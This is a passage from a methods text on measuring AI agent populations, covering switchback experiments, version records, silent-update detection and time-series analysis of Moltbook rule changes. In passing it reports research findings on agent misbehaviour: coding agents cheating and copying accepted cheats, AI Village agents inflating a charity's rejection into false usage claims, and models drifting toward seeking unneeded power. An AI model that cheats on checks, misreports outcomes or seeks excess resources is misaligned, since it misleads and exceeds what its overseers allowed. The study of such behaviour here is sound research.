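This design makes the effective sample much smaller. If each community has m agents whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of agents divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 communities of 50 agents and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 agents carry about as much information as 169 independent ones. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) applies the same logic to a planned comparison of scaffold versions. It assigns a version to an isolated pool of workers for a set period and treats all requests in that period as repeated observations of one unit.

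The two counts differ widely in Vaid's largest experiment. Vaid reports 9,167 agents, but this counts each of about 2,300 live agents once per round, and all of them belonged to 12 networks. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in networks with tight clusters of neighbours, but Vaid says the design had little power to detect this difference. The problem the agents worked on mattered more, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Adding agents to each network would have revealed little about how often cheating spreads across problems.

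If operators refuse to withhold an update from half their communities, they can instead stagger it so that every community receives it, on randomly drawn dates. In any given week, the communities still waiting show how things would have changed over time without the update. The old version has to remain available until the last community switches. The researcher should leave enough weeks before that date to see effects that build up slowly, because afterward there is no comparison group.

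### Switching back and forth in time

A researcher with only one community can alternate between the old version and the new one, dividing the study into periods and choosing the version for each period at random. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) studies such designs, which ride-hailing platforms and online marketplaces already use. Because both versions run on the same platform in the same month, a slow trend in the environment is hard to mistake for an effect of the update.

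The main danger is *carry-over*, where a condition continues to affect outcomes after it has ended. The best schedule depends on how long carry-over lasts. If there is none, the best plan is to choose the condition at random in every period, according to *Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (2025). If it lasts p periods, the simplest optimal schedule is to randomise again at periods 1, 2p + 1, 3p + 1 and so on. For agents whose behaviour takes three days to settle, that means days 1, 7, 10 and 13. Bojinov and colleagues also give a procedure for estimating the length of carry-over from data.

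Agents with persistent memory may have no such length. AI Village is a long-running project in which agents running on different companies' models pursue goals together in a group chat. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent saves notes roughly every 40 actions and shortens its memory when it grows too long. The agent keeps this memory indefinitely, even when the project sets a new goal. If a researcher switched such an agent to a new model for a week and back again, the old model would resume with notes that the new one had written.

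Such notes can also be wrong. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes how the Village's agents offered a benefits checker to charities and received a polite rejection from Heifer International. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling others that the charity's teams used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. If researchers running a switchback study had changed models during the campaign, they would have attributed the claim to the later model even though it began under the earlier one.

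Vaid's experiments suggest that earlier experience carries over much more through some channels than others. Agents first solved a problem with either an accepted cheat in view or an empty record, then solved a new problem with an empty record. When both problems came in one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents per group, the 95% confidence interval for this 7-point difference runs from about −3 to +17 points. Starting a new conversation at each model switch would therefore remove much of the carry-over, but notes could still transmit some of it.

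Wiping the agents' memory at every switch is safer, but it changes the scaffold, so the results apply only to agents that forget. It also leaves posts, shared files and other agents' memories in place. A milder remedy is to discard the first observations after each switch and vary the order of the conditions, so that the analysis can estimate the effects carried over from the previous condition. No complete solution exists yet. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) lists unlimited carry-over and spillover between units as problems for future work on its design, and a community of agents with lasting memories can have both. When separate communities are available, it is usually better to assign each one to a condition at random.

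### How many versions and how many episodes

Running more episodes makes the estimate for the tested version more precise, but it helps much less in predicting how the next version will behave, which is usually what readers want to know.

Suppose the true averages of different versions vary around a common mean with standard deviation t, and single episodes vary around their version's average with standard deviation s. A researcher tests V versions with n episodes each and uses the overall average to predict a new version. The average of the tested versions has variance t²/V + s²/(nV), and the new version adds its own deviation, with variance t². The prediction error therefore has variance

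t²(1 + 1/V) + s²/(nV)

Adding episodes shrinks only the last term. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a negotiation ends in a deal, s is at most 0.5. The table uses s = 0.5 and t = 0.15. Its last column adds a trend, discussed below, in which the outcome rises by five points with each release.

| Versions | Episodes per version | Error without a trend | Error with a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
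| 1 | 120 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 120 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Without a trend, running ten times as many episodes on one version reduces the error only from 0.22 to 0.21. Spreading the original 120 episodes over six versions instead reduces it to 0.17. Even the largest design, with an error of 0.16, predicts poorly. If the average is 50%, a new version could fall anywhere between about 18% and 82%. Adding versions cannot reduce the error below t.

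The value of t is hard to estimate. A study of one version can't estimate it at all, and an estimate of 0.15 from six versions is compatible with a true value between about 0.09 and 0.37. The estimate also depends heavily on which models are included. The three OpenAI models that Vaid tested with one accepted cheat give a t of about 0.20, and adding Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated, raises it to about 0.43.

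In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), the choice among six models accounted for 4% of the total variance in one outcome, but 36% and 49% in two others. The share in the worked example is 8%, so the example does not exaggerate how much versions can matter. The paper limits its conclusions to those six models because six are too few to describe models in general.

The formula treats versions as independent random draws, which is a serious weakness because successive models from one company share data, methods and staff, and companies deliberately change them in particular directions. If six tested versions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the error falls from 0.16 to about 0.12 when the next version belongs to the same family. It rises to about 0.19 when the next version comes from an unrelated developer, because six related versions provide only as much information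 about the common mean as 1.7 independent ones.

A trend across releases is a bigger problem for prediction, because the average of six past versions describes the middle of the series, three and a half releases before the next one. If results shift by five points per release, that average predicts worse than the newest version alone, as the last column of the table shows. A researcher can fit a straight line through the six results, but the uncertainty in its slope brings the error back to about 0.21. The trend may also change direction, as the reversals in price collusion on Vending-Bench show.

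The formula is therefore a planning aid, and the errors it predicts are too small whenever the next version differs sharply from the earlier ones. It still gives a good reason to spend money on more versions before more episodes, since only a study with several versions can reveal a trend or a wide spread among them. Successive releases from one company are best for a claim about that company's next model, while a claim about agents in general needs versions from several developers.

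### AI Village, where the roster follows the market

AI Village has included far more model versions than most laboratory studies. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* contains 31 agent records. The project has run since April 2025 and adds new frontier models from leading developers as they appear. Kozobarich reports that the Village grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours. Binksmith writes that agents now rarely leave, and mostly when a company shuts down their model. Departures were more common at first, and three of the four original models left within 22 days, according to AI Digest's timeline.

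Older agents that stay in the Village keep the same model, but their conditions change, which makes them an imperfect comparison group. The staff keep improving the scaffold, and the agents' memories keep growing. The other agents they interact with also change systematically. The Village usually has two chat rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for all the others. When a stronger model arrives, its predecessor moves to the second room. A change in the older agent's behaviour could then come from the different agents in that room or from something else that changed in the same week.

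Other changes often happened on the same day that new models joined. On 18 August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 joined as the agents received a new goal. On 22 October, Claude Haiku 4.5 joined as the running time rose from three hours to four. The dataset includes a dated log of such changes, so an analyst can see when they happened but cannot use the log to separate the effects of two changes made on the same day.

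The Village repeated its first goal, raising money for charity, a year later. The agents raised about $2,000 in 2025 and $510 in 2026, though the later models were more capable. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a loss of human interest. People could no longer join the agents' chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents had also just spent a week on social sites for AI agents, and this carried over into the fundraiser, where they aimed most of their appeals at other AIs. Tekofsky does not treat the result as a comparison of the models and likens the project to anthropology in a real village.

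The Village can separate the effects of model and scaffold a little better. For four months it ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, and the staff noticed no major difference in competence. This is useful evidence against a large scaffold effect, but it rests on an informal judgement of one agent in each scaffold, and the two agents worked in the same community.

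A second village with the same goals and a fixed roster would provide the missing comparison. Binksmith puts the cost of the existing village at about $10,000 a month, so running both would cost roughly twice that. Even then, with only one pair of villages, a single odd event could make them diverge. The fixed village would also lose an agent whenever a company shut down one of its models.

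## Recording which agents were running and detecting unannounced changes

A frozen comparison group helps only if researchers can show that it stayed the same, and they cannot estimate the effect of an update they did not notice. They therefore need to keep a *version record* with their data, which is a dated log of the model, settings, scaffold, instruction files and population mix. They also need to test the agents, because a provider or operator can change how an agent behaves without changing any name in the record.

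### What to record

The table gives an invented record for one Moltbook agent on one day. The last column shows how much of the record someone could fill in without running the agent.

| Field | Example entry for 15 July 2026 | Available to an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | claude-opus-4-5-20251101, called by its dated name | Seldom, unless the owner discloses it |
| Provider and route | Anthropic's API, with no gateway in between | No |
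| Reasoning and sampling | Effort set to "high"; median of 1,900 reasoning tokens per call; default temperature | No |
| Scaffold and system prompt | OpenClaw release of 13 July; full prompt saved | Release dates are public, but not which release an agent runs |
| Tools | Moltbook skill and web search; no shell access | Partly, from what the agent does |
| Memory | 41 notes, copied at 09:00; history last condensed on 14 July | No |
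| Instruction files | heartbeat.md, with a copy saved at each fetch | Yes, if the file is public |
| Population mix | 5% of active accounts traced to Claude models, 7% to other models, 88% unknown | Only as an estimate |

Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's output varies from run to run. Recording the full text of prompts, notes and instruction files is safer than recording a version number, because someone can edit the text without changing the number.

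The record should give a dated model name where one exists, because providers do change which version an alias refers to. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that "deepseek-chat" has referred to several successive versions. Zhang and Esposito warned that even a dated name can hide a change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes *version drift*, in which the provider keeps the model but delivers it differently, from *product drift*, in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. The response gives no sign of either change. Providers could prevent this by letting customers tie their requests to one fixed snapshot, as the hosting company Replicate does.

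The route a request takes matters because many researchers reach a model through a gateway, a company that passes requests on to providers. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o to evaluate a self-adapting agent and scored how strongly the evaluator shaped the agent's preferences. Eight runs in May 2026 gave an average score of 1.18. In June, the same protocol and the same dated model name gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation. But *EPC* (2026), which reports a reversal in GPT-4o over the same weeks, states that its requests went through two third-party gateways and that nobody had repeated them on OpenAI's own API. A gateway could have switched models or altered the requests. The difference between May and June is far too large to be chance,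 but sixteen runs through gateways can't show where the change happened. Sending a few runs directly to OpenAI in both months could have shown this.

The record needs both the reasoning effort setting and the amount the model actually reasoned, because two agents with the same setting can differ greatly in how much they reason. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a study of 1.35 million model calls, logged both. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, and GPT-5.6 Luna produced none on 60.5%. With an allowance of 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven.

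### What outsiders can find out

Moltbook data usually lack the most important field, the model each agent ran on. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) analysed 2.73 million interactions among 90,704 agents from the Moltbook Observatory Archive, a public dataset with daily exports of profiles, posts and comments. The agents ran on a mixture of Claude, GPT and open models, but the archive does not record which agent used which.

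Missing model records limit what results can show. Yee and Koh found that technical threads by several agents working together scored well below comparable threads by single agents. They warn that the joint threads may have dealt with harder problems. The agents in them may also have run on weaker models, but readers can't check this from the archive. Knowing only some of the agents' models can still leave a population's makeup very uncertain. In the example record, the share of Claude agents could be anywhere from 5% to 93%, because none or all of the unknown accounts might run on Claude.

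Coding agents are easier to identify because they leave traces on GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) catalogue these traces in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. The traces include files that configure or instruct an agent, lines in a commit (a saved change to the code) that name the agent as co-author, branch names that begin with the agent's name, and labels on pull requests. Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md are especially useful because a repository keeps dated earlier versions of them, so a researcher can often read the instructions that were in force when an agent made a particular change.

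The traces that coding agents leave in projects are incomplete. More than 40% of projects with signs of a coding agent have none in their commits, so it is unclear how much the agent did there, if anything. About 20% of projects with instruction or configuration files keep all of them out of the public repository. The traces also often omit the model. Copilot can run on models from several companies, and its commits do not show which one it used, although commits by Aider, another agent, do.

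The rules for detecting agents also go out of date. An AGENTS.md file used to indicate OpenAI's Codex, but other agents later adopted the same file name, so a study using the old rule would mistake their growth for growth in Codex. Cursor moved its rules from a .cursorrules file to a .cursor folder, so a search for the old file alone would wrongly suggest that developers were abandoning Cursor. Claude Code's workflow did not include pull requests until 29 September 2025, so a count of agents' pull requests before then would miss one of the most popular agents. Robbes and colleagues therefore keep their rules in a shared repository that records when each rule is valid. A version record for a GitHub study should include the detection rules and the dates on which the researcher applied them.

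### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to Claude Code between 4 March and 20 April 2026 that lowered the quality of its work. The model weights and the API stayed the same throughout.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. A message in the product explained the change, and most users kept the new default. Many complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

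On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles memory. The change was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw the agent repeat itself and make odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

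On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. It removed the line four days later.

| Period in 2026 | What differed for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Field that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Medium default effort | Reasoning effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium default effort; lost reasoning in resumed sessions | Reasoning effort, memory |
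| 7 to 9 April | Lost reasoning in resumed sessions | Memory |
| 10 to 15 April | None of the three changes | None |
| 16 to 19 April | Length limits | System prompt |

A study that recorded only "Claude Opus 4.6" would have pooled these five periods as if the same agent had been running throughout. Logging the scaffold's version number as well would have helped date the bug fix, which came with a numbered release. To find out what the bug did, a researcher would also have needed to log how long each session had been idle.

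The company had trouble finding the causes. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first they were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither internal use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug. One changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The length limits had passed several weeks of testing. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 only after engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time.

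Users had evidence in their own logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from researching code first towards editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not verify every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes. Researchers who keep full logs can look for such shifts afterwards, even if they did not know beforehand what to measure. InfoQ also reports complaints that Claude Code hands tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than users expect, which only the verbose logs show. The model field should therefore list the models of any helper agents.

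### Fixed probes and how many runs they need

A *probe* is a fixed task that a researcher sends to an agent repeatedly to check whether its behaviour has changed. A probe must run through the same scaffold as the agents under study, with the same defaults, to catch changes like those in Claude Code. A probe sent straight to the API would have missed all three changes. One that specified a reasoning effort would have missed the new default, and one that always opened a new session would have missed the memory bug.

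How many runs a probe needs depends on the smallest change that matters. Let p₁ be the success rate in the earlier period and p₂ the rate in the later one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each period needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. The factor 7.85 is roughly the square of 2.8, because a change has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size to be detectable at this power.

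| Success rate falls from 80% to | Runs needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 77% | 2,900 |
| 75% | 1,100 |
| 70% | 290 |
| 60% | 80 |

A few dozen runs are therefore enough to detect a large drop in the success rate, but will usually miss a fall of three percentage points, about the size of the one Anthropic eventually traced to its prompt. Small falls are easier to detect on easier tasks, because success rates near 100% vary less by chance. Detecting a fall from 95% to 92% takes about 1,060 runs per period.

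Repeating a few tasks many times provides less independent evidence than using many tasks. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked each question in six wordings but counted the question as the independent unit, because answers to different wordings are correlated. Asking the same questions in both periods and comparing the results question by question removes the effect of differences in difficulty. With 30 questions, this design could detect a shift of about three points in a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, and of 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models.

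Kaplan also recommends a *null test*, in which the researcher runs the full set of probes twice on the same unchanged model. Any difference between the two runs should be due to chance, so it shows how much apparent drift could be noise. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and suggests a silent change in infrastructure. A null test would help to interpret this result, since ordinary variation between runs could also produce it. A null test on one server can still understate the noise, because an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about three points when Kaplan ran it on different servers. Spreading the runs over several days partly addresses this, since a provider may send requests to different machines at different times.

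The probe has to use the same reasoning setting as the agents. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with the same model trained only on correct advice. One set of questions tested whether the model declined power and resources that its task did not require. The two versions were indistinguishable with reasoning on, but with reasoning off, the model trained on harmful advice gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. A probe run only with reasoning on would have missed this difference. Kaplan induced the drift on purpose in a model with nine billion parameters, so it may not be typical of provider updates.

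Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If nothing changes and a researcher runs an independent test every week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 26 weeks is 74%. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, address a similar risk, that of eventually approving a faulty version of an agent that keeps changing. They cap the total error probability and give the r-th check a share proportional to 1/r², so the total stays within the cap however many checks follow. A study of known length can divide the 5% equally among its checks. With 26 checks, each has a threshold of about 0.2%, and detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 5,800 runs per period instead of the 2,900 needed at the 5% level.

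### Comparing outputs and their probabilities

Thousands of agent runs a week are expensive. A cheaper approach is to test whether the distribution of the model's output has changed, without measuring how well the model performs.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect unannounced changes to a model. When a model generates text, it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some APIs return the highest of these probabilities. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the logarithms of the returned probabilities. These vary slightly even between identical requests, so the researchers average each token's value over several requests in each period and measure the difference between the two sets of averages. A *permutation test* then pools all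 the requests, splits them at random into two groups many times and counts how often a random split produces a difference at least as large as the observed one. If very few do, something in the model or its delivery has probably changed.

In tests on altered copies of open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. A method that compares samples of longer text would cost $146, and one that repeats 100 algebra questions would cost $332.

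The researchers also monitored 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a six-month study that relies on one endpoint has about a 35% chance of at least one change. Rates varied from 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks to zero across OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Using an open-weight model for a frozen comparison group therefore offers little protection unless the researcher also controls the server that runs it.

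Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter return these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they developed a method that needs only the text of the reply. They search for short prompts that make two tokens almost equally likely to begin the reply. At the lowest temperature, a model normally begins its reply with the same token every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that the reply always begins with the same token. The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters.

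A provider might also substitute another model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for this that applies to open-weight models, since a researcher can run a trusted copy for comparison. If the API serves the same model, its outputs should be equally likely to fall at any rank among the copy's outputs. With the same number of queries, this test detected partial substitution more reliably than two other tests.

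All these tests are sensitive to changes that may not matter, and none can show what an agent now does differently. They would also have missed the Claude Code episode, because the API had not changed. They work best as an inexpensive way to decide when to run the full set of probes. The researcher should also run the full set on fixed dates, regardless of the test results.

### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

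A probe can detect a real change that researchers then misinterpret. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. When asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4 was right 84% of the time in March and 51% in June. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step. GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76%. OpenAI offered the two snapshots as separate versions, so the study shows how much an update can change a model's behavior, but not that a dated version changed without notice.

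Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost ability, but *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that only its behaviour had changed. In an early version of the study, every test number was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all composite, so the critics concluded that both versions were guessing.

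Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test, and that version produced the 84% and 51%. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 50%, so the March version was doing more than guessing. The critics may have reached a different conclusion because they chose different composites. They left out every composite with a factor below 30, but about 95% of composites in the range that Chen and colleagues used have such a factor. A model that tried a few small divisors and otherwise answered "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' test and seem to be guessing on the critics' test.

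For code, Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if it would not run exactly as written, and the June version often failed because it added text around the code. The critics objected that this did not test whether the code was correct. Both measures matter in a study of interacting agents, because other agents respond to what they receive, and a program that expects only code may fail on a correct answer with an explanation attached. Separate scores for correctness, format and length would show which of them had changed. Including questions with different correct answers also prevents a change in the model's most frequent guess from looking like a gain or loss of ability.

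### Probing agents in pairs

Even a good set of probes can miss a change if it tests only one agent at a time. Suppose an update leaves a seller agent's answers to scripted buyers unchanged but makes it more stubborn when a live buyer also refuses to move. Its probe scores will stay level while far more deals on the platform fail. Agents can behave very differently alone than with others. Vaid's coding agents, for example, rarely cheated alone but nearly always did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A single-agent probe would barely detect an update that changed only how readily agents copy each other.

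A *paired probe* uses a short task for two agents, such as agreeing on a price or reviewing a pull request. In each period, the researcher runs the studied agent with a script, with a copy of itself, and with a reference agent, whose open-weight model and scaffold the researcher keeps unchanged on their own computer. If the results change with both the copy and the reference agent but not with the script, the update has probably changed how the studied agent responds to live partners. If the results change only with the copy, the change appears when both sides have the update.

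Each pair counts as one observation because the two agents share an outcome. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of negotiations that end in a deal takes about 385 pairs in each period for each type of partner. Some changes will appear only in larger groups, as in Anthropic's test where four agents had to pool their facts. A researcher who expects such changes also needs a group version of the probe.

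The reference agent will also become less typical of the agents on the platform as newer agents replace older ones. The researcher can add a newer reference agent every few months, but should run the old and new ones together for at least one period. Otherwise a change of partner could look like a change in the agent under study.

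## Estimating what an update did to a live population

A version record gives the date of an update but not its effect. Researchers who could not randomise or stagger the update usually compare the population before and after that date. This comparison is hard to interpret because a live platform would have changed over the weeks being compared anyway.

### Interrupted time series

An *interrupted time series* is a set of regular measurements, such as posts per day, that spans a change on a known date. The researcher fits a trend to the measurements before the change, extends it past that date and compares it with the measurements after it. The extended trend is the *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the change.

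Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the standard model, which is equivalent to

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Here T is time, T₀ is the date of the change, and X is 0 before that date and 1 after it. β₁ is the trend before the change, β₂ is the immediate jump, and β₃ is the change in slope. One example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital data and a model that allowed only a jump, the estimated fall in admissions for acute coronary events was 11% (95% confidence interval 7.5% to 13.6%).

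The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the update. Suppose posts on a platform fall by 5% a day for reasons unrelated to any update. The average for the seven days after any date will then be 30% below the average for the seven days before it. Comparing the two averages will therefore show a 30% "effect" on every date, which disappears when the researcher fits the trend.

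Researchers can test the assumption in several ways. They can repeat the analysis on *placebo dates*, when nothing changed, and should find no effect. They can list other events that happened near the date of the update, and add a *control series*, a group or outcome that the update should not have affected. If someone later withdraws the update, its effect should reverse. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise deciding beforehand whether to expect a jump, a gradual change or a delay, because choosing the best-fitting shape after seeing the data makes it easier to mistake noise for an effect.

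Short series need particular care because neighbouring days resemble each other. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.7 and fades steadily over longer gaps, an average of seven daily totals is about as precise as an average of two independent ones.

### Six changes to Moltbook's instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues applied a simple version of this method to Moltbook. They used files from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, including 27 copies of skill.md, which describes what agents can do on the site, 12 of the heartbeat.md checklist and two of rules.md, which sets limits. For most outcomes, they compared the average over the seven days before each of the six changes with the average over the seven days after. They did not fit the trends that preceded each change or give confidence intervals for the effects.

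Other events fell inside the same windows. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) dates a security breach to 31 January and the site's restart to 3 February. OpenClaw added support for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw AI Framework v2026.2.17 Adds Anthropic Claude Support*.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect | Other events in the windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | None visible | Site four days old; breach and restart |
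| 5 February | Checks every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Median time to first comment up from 36 to 51 seconds | Restart; release of Claude Opus 4.6 the same day; new-agent caps |
| 8 February | Caps on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions down 88% | Restart; more frequent checks; surge in posts on 11 and 12 February |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community | Cryptocurrency posts there down 83% | Same surge; OpenClaw release |
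| 25 February | Verification puzzles; looser rules on following | Posts up 160%; spam up from 8.3% to 15.6% of posts | Redesigned checklist |
| About 1 March | Redesigned checklist | Posts down 48% | Surge in posts after 25 February |

The changes came so close together that most windows contain at least one other change. A placebo test with seven-day windows needs 14 days without a change, but the longest gap between changes was 11 days.

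### The new-agent caps

The caps limited agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. Average first-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Nearly all of the drop was in comments, which fell from about 29 to 0.4, while posts fell only from 3.8 to 3.6.

A cap of 20 comments is unlikely to explain an average of 0.4. If no agent had exceeded the existing limit of 100 comments a day, cutting off every agent at 20 would still have left an average of almost six. This calculation is only a guide, because some accounts evidently got around the limits. The most active one averaged well over 1,000 actions a day. The average of 3.6 posts after the change was also above the new cap of three. Either Moltbook did not enforce the cap on everyone, or the first day the researchers measured did not match the 24 hours the cap covered.

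Daily comments across the whole platform peaked at 2.2 million between 4 and 6 February, then fell below 10,000 on 11 and 12 February. Whatever caused this drop probably also made new agents comment less.

This is the only one of the six changes with an obvious untreated group, because the caps did not apply to agents older than 24 hours. A *difference-in-differences* analysis would subtract the change among older agents from the change among new ones. If comments by older agents fell by a similar proportion, the caps did little. Zerhoudi and colleagues do not report this comparison. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the number of new agents rose from 24,478 to 68,629 between the two weeks and the later arrivals may have been different kinds of agent.

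### The cryptocurrency filter

On 14 February, skill.md gained an instruction for agents not to post cryptocurrency promotion or financial spam in m/general, which held 63% of all posts on the site. Cryptocurrency posts there fell 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But their share of posts in m/general fell only 4.8 percentage points, from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts were falling too.

By these figures, all other posts in m/general fell 79%, from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day. If cryptocurrency posts had also fallen 79%, there would have been about 5,100 a day after the change. The actual number was 18% lower than that, which is a better estimate of the filter's effect than the full 83% fall. The earlier week included the surge of 11 and 12 February, when posts across the site reached almost 149,000 in a day, so a large fall was likely even without the filter.

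Other posts are an imperfect control series, since an agent that stops promoting tokens may post about something else. The filter could also have worked slowly. By the week before 25 February, the cryptocurrency share had fallen to 15.1%. Agents don't have to fetch skill.md again after installing it, so some may have used the old text for days. Only Moltbook's operators could compare early and late recipients, and only if their server logs record when each agent fetched the new file.

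It is also unclear whether agents obeyed the instruction or the server removed their posts. A later copy of the skill file, published as *moltbook* on ClawHub, a site that distributes skills for OpenClaw, says that Moltbook automatically removes cryptocurrency posts from communities that do not allow them. If Moltbook already did this in February, the fall is weak evidence about whether agents follow written instructions.

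### Verification and the redesigned checklist

Moltbook documented two changes on 25 February. Agents had to solve a short maths puzzle before a new post became public, and the advice on following other agents changed from "be VERY selective" to something more permissive. Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day. Both changes applied to every agent from the same date, so no analysis of the daily totals can separate their effects.

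Most of the additional posts never became public. The share of posts that had passed verification fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, so verified posts rose only 19%, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. A study of what agents read would therefore find a much smaller change than the 160% rise in total posts. Some of the unverified posts may have been repeat attempts by agents that had not solved the verification puzzle.

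If 60.3% of posts in the week before the change had already passed verification, some form of verification was probably running before skill.md described it. The date an instruction file changes is therefore not always the date the platform changed.

The redesign of heartbeat.md replaced an eight-step checklist with a four-step one. The new checklist made replying to comments on the agent's own posts the top priority, and it included instructions to upvote whatever the agent enjoyed and not to post just because time had passed. Posts then fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute directly to the instruction about posting.

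That attribution is weak because the comparison starts from the surge that followed 25 February. Even after the fall, agents were posting 45% more than in the week before the surge. If the surge was temporary, posts would have fallen even without the redesign. Only four days of data follow the change, too few to show whether the lower level lasted.

The date of the redesign is also uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues put it at about 1 March but split the data at 5 March, when the Wayback Machine first captured the new file. If 1 March is right, the new instructions were already in place for more than half of the "before" week.

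### Explicit steps and general advice

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits and explicit steps in the checklist change what agents do, while general advice does not. For example, skill.md encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Every posting example in the archived files used m/general, and most posts went there. Agents plausibly carry out the steps in front of them and neglect a recommendation in a separate reference file.

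But the six changes do not fit this rule well. The first hard limit, on comments, had no visible effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the largest fall in posts to an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and that instruction reads more like advice than a limit or a step.

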